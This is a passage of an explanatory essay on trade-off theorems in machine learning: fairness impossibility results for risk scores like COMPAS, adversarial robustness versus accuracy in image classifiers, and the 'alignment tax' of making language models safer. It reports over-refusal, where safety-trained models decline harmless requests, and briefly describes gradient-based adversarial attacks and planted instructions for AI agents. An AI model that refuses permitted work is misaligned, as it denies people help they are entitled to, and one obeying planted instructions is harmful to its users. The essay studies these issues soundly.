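Separation means that, for any cutoff, the same share t of reoffenders and the same share f of non-reoffenders score above it in both groups. If a group's base rate of reoffending is p, the share of the whole group above the cutoff is pt + (1 − p)f. This share differs between the groups by the gap in their base rates times (t − f). Independence requires that difference to be zero, so if the base rates differ, t must equal f at every cutoff, and the score carries no information about who will reoffend.

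When groups reoffend at different rates, no score, even a useless one, can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in every group. If the groups also had the same distribution of scores, as independence requires, their overall reoffending rates would be equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof also applies to separation and sufficiency if we replace each score with the reoffending rate of the people who have it. Sufficiency makes the new scores calibrated within each group, and separation makes their averages match between the groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. If the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, the equation in the proof can then hold only if prediction is perfect.

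A useful but imperfect score can therefore meet at most one of the three, whereas a trilemma would allow two. The table above shows more options because separation combines two demands, one about reoffenders and one about everyone else, and a designer can drop just one. The conflicts differ in importance. Chouldechova considers one form of independence, giving high-risk labels to equal shares of each group, hard to justify in predicting crime, though she considers equal shares often desirable in hiring.

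### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

Smola and Smola take their title from a more general theorem that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion compares some average between the two groups. For example, two groups can have the same average age and the same share of people over 40 but differ in the share over 65. If that share is added to the list, the groups can still differ in other ways.

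The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion is met when the difference has no component in that direction. A finite list of directions can't span the whole space, so two groups can meet every criterion on the list and still differ. The direction of that difference then gives another criterion, which is not met. This can happen even if the base rates are equal.

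The theorem is correct, but it sets a very high standard because it treats any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. If two groups of loan applicants differed only in how many own a bicycle, the theorem would guarantee that some criterion fails, but not that anyone would care about it. Smola and Smola note that if people care only about combinations of a fixed number of features, that number of checks is enough. They also measured how much difference remained on real data after satisfying the best possible criteria, which are the directions in which the data vary most. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria.

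### How much a tolerance changes

Exact equality is a strange thing to demand of statistics about people, and all of these theorems weaken once some error is acceptable. Smola and Smola work out how much for the conflict between independence and separation. For a yes/no decision, call the difference between its true and false positive rates the signal. They prove that

signal ≤ (gap in selection rates + gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

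where the gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Suppose a label catches 70% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else, a signal of 40 points. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, the two gaps on top must add up to at least 8 points. With equal error rates, all 8 fall on the selection rates, so the label goes to 50% of one group and 42% of the other. For base rates of 50% and 45% the minimum is 2 points.

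Their method for reaching this limit chooses cutoffs at random, with different odds for each group. They tested it on COMPAS and two income datasets, using ten random splits of each. Equalizing error rates made predictions less informative than they could have been for the group that was easier to predict, but never for the other group.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their own theorem, which covers the conflict in the COMPAS dispute. If all three of their conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then one of two things must be true. Either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or reoffenders have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). The function grows quickly:

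| Tolerance ε | f(ε) | What the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.105 | Base rates within about 10 points, or nearly perfect prediction |
| 5% | 0.32 | Base rates within 32 points, or an average score of at least 0.68 for reoffenders |
| 20% | 0.94 | Almost nothing |

At a tolerance of 1%, the theorem still rules out a realistic COMPAS, with its gap of 12 points. It no longer does at 5%, but that alone doesn't prove that a good score exists.

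Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explored the space that the approximate theorem leaves open. They started with false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, allowing each to differ by up to γ between the groups. If the base rates differ by g, and g is at least 2γ, then a share 4γ/g − 4γ²/g² of all combinations of the two error rates is acceptable. For a gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 5, that is 75%. (The figure counts useless classifiers as well as good ones.)

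Predictive value is harder to match across groups than accuracy, but allowing a small difference in it can make equal error rates possible. With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, Chouldechova's identity allows a label to miss 30% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 23% of non-reoffenders in both groups, provided that 76% of the people it flags in the first group reoffend and 66% in the second. Achieving these rates would still require building an instrument that accurate.

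Bell and colleagues tested whether real data allow such solutions using five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and an American population survey. Using several outcomes and ways of grouping people, they produced 32 cases. In each case, a program searched for a set of people to select, such as students to receive tutoring. At most 70% of those selected could actually have the outcome in question, and the ratio between groups had to stay between 0.8 and 1.2 for each of the three measures (FPR, FNR and PPV). The program also varied how many people could be selected, because real services have limited places.

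It found a solution for every number of places in 15 cases, for some numbers in 14, and for none in three. One of those three was the German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Comparing travel times by race was easier, even though the gap was 21 points rather than 18, because the base rates were closer to 50%.

The result is encouraging, but the program had access to everyone's true outcome when it made its selection, and no real predictor has that information. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that fair selections exist, but not how to train a model that finds one.

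The other weakness is in their finding that fairness is easier to achieve when places are scarce. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, and solutions existed only when the program selected 5% to 10% of patients. If it selects 5%, it must miss about 94% of the diabetics. Missing 98% of diabetic women and 90% of diabetic men would pass, because 98 is within 20% of 90, and the other two measures can pass as well. But that selection would find diabetic men five times as often as diabetic women, so comparing miss rates is a poor test of fairness when the program misses almost everyone.

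The two papers do not contradict each other. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 corresponds roughly to the last row of the table, where the approximate theorem rules out almost nothing. The practical question is how large a difference people should accept, and no proof can settle that. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics and state how much inconsistency they will tolerate. Each metric captures what some people mean by fairness, so deleting one to make the rest consistent also removes those people's view. Dai and Xiao add that training on conflicting goals can make models more robust, but one of their main examples is a model that labels objects and estimates depth in images, a task very different from bail decisions.

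### Separating the score from the decision

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about a score, while Chouldechova's is about a label. A court can use both a score and a label. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) want the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates.

The label with error rates of 30% and 23% shows how this can work. Everyone it flags gets a score of 0.76 in the first group and 0.66 in the second, and everyone else gets 0.29 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated. A judge who treats any score above 0.54 as high risk, whatever the defendant's race, makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. The impossibility theorem still holds for the scores, which average about 0.40 among non-reoffenders in the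 first group and 0.31 in the second, but it no longer affects who gets the label.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this is possible exactly when some decision rule meets two conditions. Its error rates must be equal across the two groups, and in each group the reoffending rate must be at least the cutoff among people it flags and below the cutoff among the rest. More informative data make such a rule easier to find. On the real COMPAS scores, with a cutoff of 0.54, their algorithm removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

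They also tried a weaker goal in lending, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent and bills. The most accurate score approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. Their method approved 72.7% of both groups and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. The common approach of leaving sensitive features out of the data approved only 60.3% and 51.8% of the two groups, and the lender lost more.

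This method does get around the impossibility result, but it has drawbacks. The predictive value of a decision still differs between groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The method changes some people's scores at random, so two defendants with identical records can get different scores. Using it also requires knowing roughly what cutoff the decision maker will use.

### Changing the decision instead

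Green objects to the question itself, arguing that the conflict appears because researchers judge the fairness of a single decision without considering what comes before and after it. Even a decision that is fair by this standard can reproduce an injustice. For example, a college that holds all applicants to the same grade standard passes on the effects of unequal schools. Green wants reformers to reduce both the inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm that unfavorable decisions cause.

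The mathematics supports both suggestions. Equal base rates are one of the theorem's two exceptions. As for the harm, Chouldechova shows that if everyone with a high-risk label gets a longer penalty, the average penalty for people who would not have reoffended differs between the groups by the difference in false positive rates times the penalty the label adds. With false positive rates of 30% and 13%, and a label that adds 100 days in jail, such people spend 17 more days there on average in the first group than in the second. If the label adds 10 days, the difference is 1.7 days. Some agencies use risk scores to offer support, in which case a false positive may be a benefit.

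Calling this an escape from the theorem somewhat overstates it, though, because schools and neighbourhoods take decades to change, and a judge with a defendant in court today still faces the same conflict. Green's argument is more convincing as a reason to ask whether courts should use such scores for detention at all.

### Language models

A language model can do the same kind of job as COMPAS. If a company uses one to sort job applications into yes and no, the answers include false positives and false negatives, and Chouldechova's identity applies to them. But most uses of language models don't produce a label that somebody can later check. An email draft, for example, has no false positive rate, so the theorems don't apply to it.

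Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that this makes matters worse. They claim that general-purpose language models can't be fair even by a single rigorous standard, and give four main reasons:

- Developers can't hide sensitive attributes from the model, because ordinary text is full of them. Without the word "Portugal", a story about a woman who grew up there and finds it easy to travel in South America stops making sense. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from their writing.
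- Some standards no longer fit. A fair search engine might send visitors to different websites in proportion to their relevance. A chatbot that explains how to roast coffee may send nobody to the sites it learned from.
- One model serves many populations and purposes, which call for different standards.
- Products combine several models, and fair parts don't guarantee a fair whole.

These are good reasons to distrust anyone who certifies a language model as fair in general. Despite the paper's title, they aren't an impossibility theorem, because they show that the task is unmanageably large or badly defined rather than contradictory. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts, which would be pointless if fairness were impossible there too. They also say that conflicting group metrics can't be met in real settings "even to an approximation". That is too strong, because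 Kleinberg and colleagues' own bound leaves plenty of room to meet them to within a tolerance of 5%.

Their criticism of existing tests is more useful. Most tests of bias in language models look for associations, such as whether a model writes more violent sentences about Muslims or gives different advice to men and women. These tests can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't show that a model meets any of the definitions of fairness above.

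*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) offers theorems that extend to generated text. The first replaces error rates with any loss that can't be negative, such as the number of mistakes in a translation. Suppose that even the best possible system makes ten mistakes per page in one dialect and two in another. The numbers can be made equal only if the second rises to at least ten. The theorem is sound, but it mainly shows that strict equality can mean making things worse for one group without helping the other, which few people want.

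Than's second theorem is about yes/no classification with limited data. Even if a perfect rule exists, there are worst cases in which one group's expected loss, divided by the other's, is at least 1/4. (If the second loss is very small, a minimum value replaces it.) Than concludes that no learning method can guarantee fairness without further assumptions. But a ratio of 1 means equal losses, so a lower limit of 1/4 doesn't by itself rule out fairness. Than's third point is easier to accept. If a model can't represent what it needs to serve some group well, more data won't help.

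Dai and Xiao's parallel case is political neutrality, a fairness goal that applies more naturally to chatbots. Philosophers have long argued that complete neutrality is unattainable, though Joseph Raz added that it can be a matter of degree. Dai and Xiao describe a study based on this idea that tested ways to approximate neutrality, using nine language models and 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views did well on fairness but risked giving people more information than they could use.

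## Accuracy against resistance to altered inputs in image classifiers

The fairness theorems apply to every score, but the best-known theorem about image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows, applies to data that researchers invented. People cite it for the claim that a classifier can't be both highly accurate and hard to fool. This claim is older than similar ones about the safety and usefulness of language models, and a public leaderboard has tracked progress against it for years, so we can check whether the supposed limit held as techniques improved.

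### Two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. For example, a network that correctly recognises a horse in a photograph may confidently call it a truck after an attacker adds a particular faint pattern, although a person sees no difference. To find the pattern, attackers calculate how each pixel affects the network's error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

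Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Under the usual rule, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Two numbers then describe a classifier:

- Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly however an attacker alters them within the bound.

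Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. On the leaderboard, a network with ordinary training has 94.8% ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

Nobody can try every possible alteration, so researchers attack a classifier and count the images it still gets right. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard to address this problem by testing every model with the same strong set of attacks, AutoAttack, and inviting better attacks from outsiders. A 2024 copy of the table, on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, includes one defence whose measured accuracy under attack dropped from 18.5% to 7.4% when a stronger attack was used, and another that dropped from 71.3% to 64.2%. Some networks come with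 a mathematical proof that no alteration within the bound will change certain answers, but they can be less accurate on unaltered images. One network in the table has such a proof for 32% of the test images and gets only 45% right when nobody attacks it.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks each batch of images and then adjusts the network to label the altered versions correctly. This works, but it tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the loss on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their network had an ordinary accuracy of 92.2% after ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training against changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 steps. The network trained against 8-step changes had a robust accuracy of only 42% at 8 steps.

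### A theorem about invented data

Tsipras and colleagues asked whether a better training method could avoid the loss of accuracy. They invented a kind of data for which they proved that no method could.

Each example has a label, +1 or −1, with equal probability. The classifier predicts the label from a list of numbers called features. The first feature is strong, and equals the label with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are weak. Each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η if the label is +1 and on −η if it is −1.

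Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99.8% of the time. To get the highest ordinary accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the label were reversed.

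The theorem states that if a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so an ordinary error of 1% caps robust accuracy at 19%. To see why, take 1,000 ordinary examples, of which the strong feature is wrong in about 50. A classifier with 1% error makes only 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right, which requires following the weak features over the strong one at least 80% of the time when they disagree. In 1,000 attacked examples, the strong feature is right in about 950, but the attack has made the weak features contradict it. The classifier can't distinguish these 950 from the 50 ordinary examples in which the features disagreed, so it wrongly follows the weak features in at least 80% of them and gets at most 190 right.

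In the other 50 attacked examples, all the features point to the wrong label. To get any of these right, the classifier would have to predict the opposite of what every feature indicates. Doing the same on ordinary examples would use up its 10 permitted mistakes and gain fewer correct answers under attack. In general, let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples in which the strong feature agrees with the weak ones, and B its error rate when they disagree. Its ordinary error is pA + (1 − p)B, and its accuracy under this attack is (1 − p)A + pB. Since p is at least one half, its accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times its ordinary error.

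The argument relies on indistinguishability, like the proof about the servers in Lisbon and Oslo. It applies to every possible classifier, and more training data wouldn't help because the conflict is in the data.

The price of robustness in this invented world is surprisingly low, however:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
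| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. It loses four points of ordinary accuracy and gains 76 points of robust accuracy, a trade that most people who worry about attackers would accept. The theorem rules out near-perfect accuracy of both kinds, but a classifier can still be good at both. The theorem is also a dilemma rather than a trilemma, because it concerns only two properties.

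Tsipras and colleagues were cautious about how widely this result applies, as the "may" in their title suggests. They found similar behaviour in a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. As it used more of the weakly informative pixels, it became more accurate and less robust. Applying the theorem to photographs requires the bridging assumption that photographs are like the invented data.

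### The reply from real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) challenged that assumption in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In the invented data the two classes overlap, since any set of weak features can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four real image collections, taking the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's 8 steps out of 255 are 0.031 on this scale.

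| Images | Attacker's bound | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Animal photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from the house-number and animal datasets. All the distances between images of different classes are more than twice the attacker's bound. This matters because they also proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly even after any alteration smaller than r.

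The proof constructs a classifier that assigns each picture to the class containing the closest possible image. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. Altering it by less than r leaves it less than r from the cat class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still answers "cat". Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the way people train networks and isn't inherent in image classification.

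Both theorems are correct, and Yang and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for these images. But separation is a mild condition. Two CIFAR-10 photographs satisfy it if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs enough, and photographs of a cat and a truck should differ by at least that much. The proof also builds its classifier from every possible image of every class. With a limited training set, a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any of a cat. As with Bell and colleagues' fair selections, proving that a solution exists doesn't show how to find it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured separation only in samples, while the theorem is about all the images that could turn up.

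Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, real networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training makes those features useless. The measured distances are evidence against the claim that the conflict is inevitable, but not against this explanation of how real networks lose accuracy.

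Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that methods were to blame. An adversarially trained network resisted their attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, but on only 44% of new ones. So the network was capable of being accurate and robust at once, and what it failed to do was carry this over to unfamiliar pictures. A standard remedy for that failure is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. When they added it to one of the best methods, robust accuracy on house numbers rose from 54% to 62%, and ordinary accuracy rose too, from 92% to 94%. On handwritten digits the trade-off disappeared. Their most robust network had an ordinary accuracy of 99.6%, against 99.5% with ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 98.7%. (They used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so their robust figures are somewhat flattering.)

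### How the record moved

If the invented data were a good model of photographs, more training images would not remove the conflict. In practice, more images raised both kinds of accuracy. These are some of the leading results on CIFAR-10, all for changes of about 8 steps:

| Year | What the network used | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
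| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2019 method was a form of self-training, in which a classifier guesses the labels of extra photographs and a new network trains on those labels. From 2021, researchers used other AI models to generate almost unlimited new pictures of cats and trucks.

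The model table that Croce and colleagues publish allows some cleaner comparisons. In 2020 one team trained the same large network with and without extra photographs. The extra photographs raised ordinary accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. A smaller network with extra photographs reached 89.5% and 62.8%, so size also improved both numbers. The network's design matters too. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) describes a network with 147 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that reached 61.1% robust accuracy, while an earlier network with 267 million had reached 60.1%.

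Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated images and fitted formulas that predict how well a given combination will do. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its computing budget and had seen too few images. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same budget, beat it by about a point. They then used a larger computing budget to set the 2024 record.

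It still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026. A rival method had scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, but a tailored attack reduced that to 73.1%. The leaderboard may be missing some recent progress, since its newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

Bunzel also calculated how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, which papers on robustness rarely report. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% accuracy, and 7.6 points below an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the average losses are 29.5 and 17.5 points. According to RobustBench, the leading robust model on CIFAR-100 has 75.2% ordinary and 42.7% robust accuracy.

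Those averages include many old models, so they overstate how much less accurate robust models are now. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The 2024 record holder, at 93.7%, is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the leaderboard's own table. That comparison favors the record holder, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images that might have helped an ordinary network too. A combination of an ordinary and a robust network reaches 95.2% ordinary accuracy, higher than the leaderboard's ordinary network, and 69.7% robust accuracy. A fair test would train the same network on the same images with and without attacks, but for about half of the robust models, Bunzel had to use a related design because no ordinary result existed for the exact one.

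### Why a gap remains

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem still holds for the synthetic data they constructed. For photographs, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness has become much less severe, and no proof sets a limit on further improvement. Yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 20 percentage points below ordinary accuracy, even though ordinary classifiers label almost all of its images correctly.

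One explanation for the trade-off is a shortage of training examples. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data, learning to be robust takes far more examples than learning to be accurate, although a classifier trained on unlimited examples can be both. Another explanation is that networks are too small, or that robust classifiers are harder to compute. A third is that some altered images no longer match their labels.

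The formulas in Bartoldson and colleagues' study have room for all three. The simplest is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where the loss measures how badly the network does on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. (B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.) The first term shrinks as networks grow and the second as data accumulate. E is what would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. From their estimate of E, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ calculations, several hundred million times as many as their record run.

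To find out what E might consist of, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to label them. By their criteria, 727 of the altered images no longer matched the original label. Some had become a blur, while others clearly showed something else, so people and the network made the same mistake. If people labeled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average score on the whole test would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

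This complicates Yang and colleagues' reply. An alteration within the bound can't turn one photograph in the collection into one from another class, but it can turn a photograph of a horse into a picture that people wouldn't call a horse. A classifier with a perfect robust score would still have to answer "horse", so nobody needs a perfect score on those images.

The match between the two 90% figures is only suggestive, because one is extrapolated far beyond any experiment and the other depends on three people working on the study. E could also include a real conflict of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described, or a weakness shared by all the training methods tested. Unclear images explain the ceiling on robust accuracy better than they explain why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy. They could contribute to that drop, though, since Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that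 attacks during training also produce images that don't fit their labels, and a network trained on these learns mistakes.

The bound is also a poor guide to failures outside the laboratory. Croce and colleagues tested several networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 39%, although adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of distortion. Real attackers also don't have to keep to 8 steps per colour value, and someone who plants instructions for an AI agent can write whatever they like. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car hardly ever sees tampered road signs. Any loss of ordinary accuracy would affect the car at every sign, in return for protection against one narrow kind of attack.

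## Whether making a language model safer makes it less capable

Training an image classifier to resist attacks usually costs it some ordinary accuracy, and many people expect language models to pay a similar price for safety. The alignment tax is the capability or usefulness that a model loses because someone made it safer. But people who speak of a trade-off between safety and capability may have any of four losses in mind:

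- Lost skill: the model gets worse at tasks unrelated to safety, such as algebra or translation.
- Over-refusal: the model could answer a harmless request but declines.
- Running costs: safety checks use up computing power, time or users' privacy.
- Delay: customers wait while the developer tests or repairs a model.

A model can refuse requests without having lost the ability to answer them. One that declines every question about viruses may retain all its knowledge of virology, and its developer could quickly make that knowledge available to hospitals. If training removes a skill, someone has to train the model again to restore it.

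No general theorem says that safety must cost anything in any of these senses. The closest thing to one is an inequality:

capability of the best safe model ≤ capability of the best model of any kind

The inequality holds because the models on the left are among those on the right, which is also why robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. But the two sides may be equal, and real models of either kind fall well short of the maximum. Safety training can therefore leave a model's skills alone or even improve them, and only experiments can show which happens.

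### Lost skill in early chatbots

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. The best-known early measurements came a year later, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and GPT-3 then learned to write answers that the second model scored highly.

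People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But RLHF lowered scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English.

The remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training, predicting the next word of ordinary text, into the RLHF. This reduced the drops in score on all four tests. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, while the other three stayed somewhat below. People liked the answers as much as before. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A more obvious remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from GPT-3, made the answers worse and never fully restored the reading scores.

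Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of many sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. After RLHF, the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better on questions given without worked examples and about equally well on questions given with them. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming. If safety itself caused the loss of skill, the loss shouldn't disappear in larger models. Small models may have too little capacity to learn new behavior without overwriting old skills.

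In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. The training did make the model's stated confidence a worse guide to how often it was right, which exam scores don't measure.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety training on capability, because RLHF trains a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. A capability gain from the helpfulness training could hide a loss from the harmlessness training.

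### The safety tax on reasoning models

The worry returned in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a two-stage experiment. The first stage trained models to reason, which made them better at hard problems but more likely to answer harmful questions. The second tried to restore their safety by training them on examples of safe behaviour. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, trained models to refuse with little reasoning, while the other, SafeChain, included chains of reasoning.

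DirectRefusal and SafeChain both made the models safer but worse at reasoning. DirectRefusal cut reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points in LIMO, another reasoning model. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so the researchers conjectured that they would disrupt the smaller DeepSeek model's reasoning less. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in that model than in others, so the trade-off between safety and reasoning remained.

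A loss of 15 points is far larger than any in the earlier studies of big models, but the study's design makes it hard to attribute the loss to safety training. Training a model for a while on only brief replies should make it worse at long calculations, whatever the replies are about. A comparison with equally brief, harmless replies would separate the effect of brevity from that of safety training. The first stage also points to forgetting, in which each stage of training erodes what the model learned earlier, since training on reasoning alone had damaged safety in the same way.

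*Safety Tax* itself limits the claim to training in this sequence. Others have been less careful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which puts the conclusion into the definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a better one. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards. Then

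safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if the score fell, and 0 otherwise

A safety method that lowers a model's score from 80% to 77% has an alignment tax of three points, and one that raises the score to 82% has none, so whether a method has a tax is an empirical question.

Researchers have tried many ways to lower it:

- Change the examples. Safety data with shorter chains of reasoning give a better trade-off, and other projects rewrite the data to resemble what the model would write anyway.
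- Protect part of the network. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest learn to be safe.
- Merge models. Averaging the parameters of a model before and after RLHF kept more of its skills than the other remedies in one comparison.
- Change the training signal. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can check.

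According to the 2025 survey, a slight loss of capability remained even with the methods it covered. That is a much weaker finding than a loss of 15 points, and it applies to the techniques of one year.

### From refusals to partial answers

A model can keep all its skills and still be less useful because it refuses too much. If a model can only comply or refuse, its developer can reduce harmful answers by making it refuse more readily, but it will then also refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic reported this trade-off in cyber-related coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

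In 2025 OpenAI reduced the tradeoff between safety and usefulness by giving its models options between answering fully and refusing. Suppose a worried parent or, very occasionally, a poisoner asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A model trained either to answer fully or to refuse has to guess who is asking, and it may turn the parent away or tell the poisoner everything. It could instead list the products to keep apart, describe the symptoms of exposure and leave out how to produce the gas in quantity. That answer is useful to the parent and gives the poisoner almost no help, so the model doesn't need to guess.

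*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains how OpenAI trains models to be as helpful as they safely can. A model first learns from examples that reason about the written safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how much harm they could do. It also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal, so a bare refusal seldom earns the highest reward on a borderline question.

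GPT-5, which had this training, was safer on ambiguous requests and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Its remaining mistakes were also less serious. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the new method caused the improvement, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave similar results. *ALTSTEER* (2026) later extended the idea to requests that a model should still refuse, steering the model towards explaining its refusal and offering a constructive alternative.

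### The price of screening

Many companies also use safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that such a system increased the computation needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a version that needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier reading every exchange in full. This version runs a simple check on every exchange and a more computationally intensive one only on those that look suspicious, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

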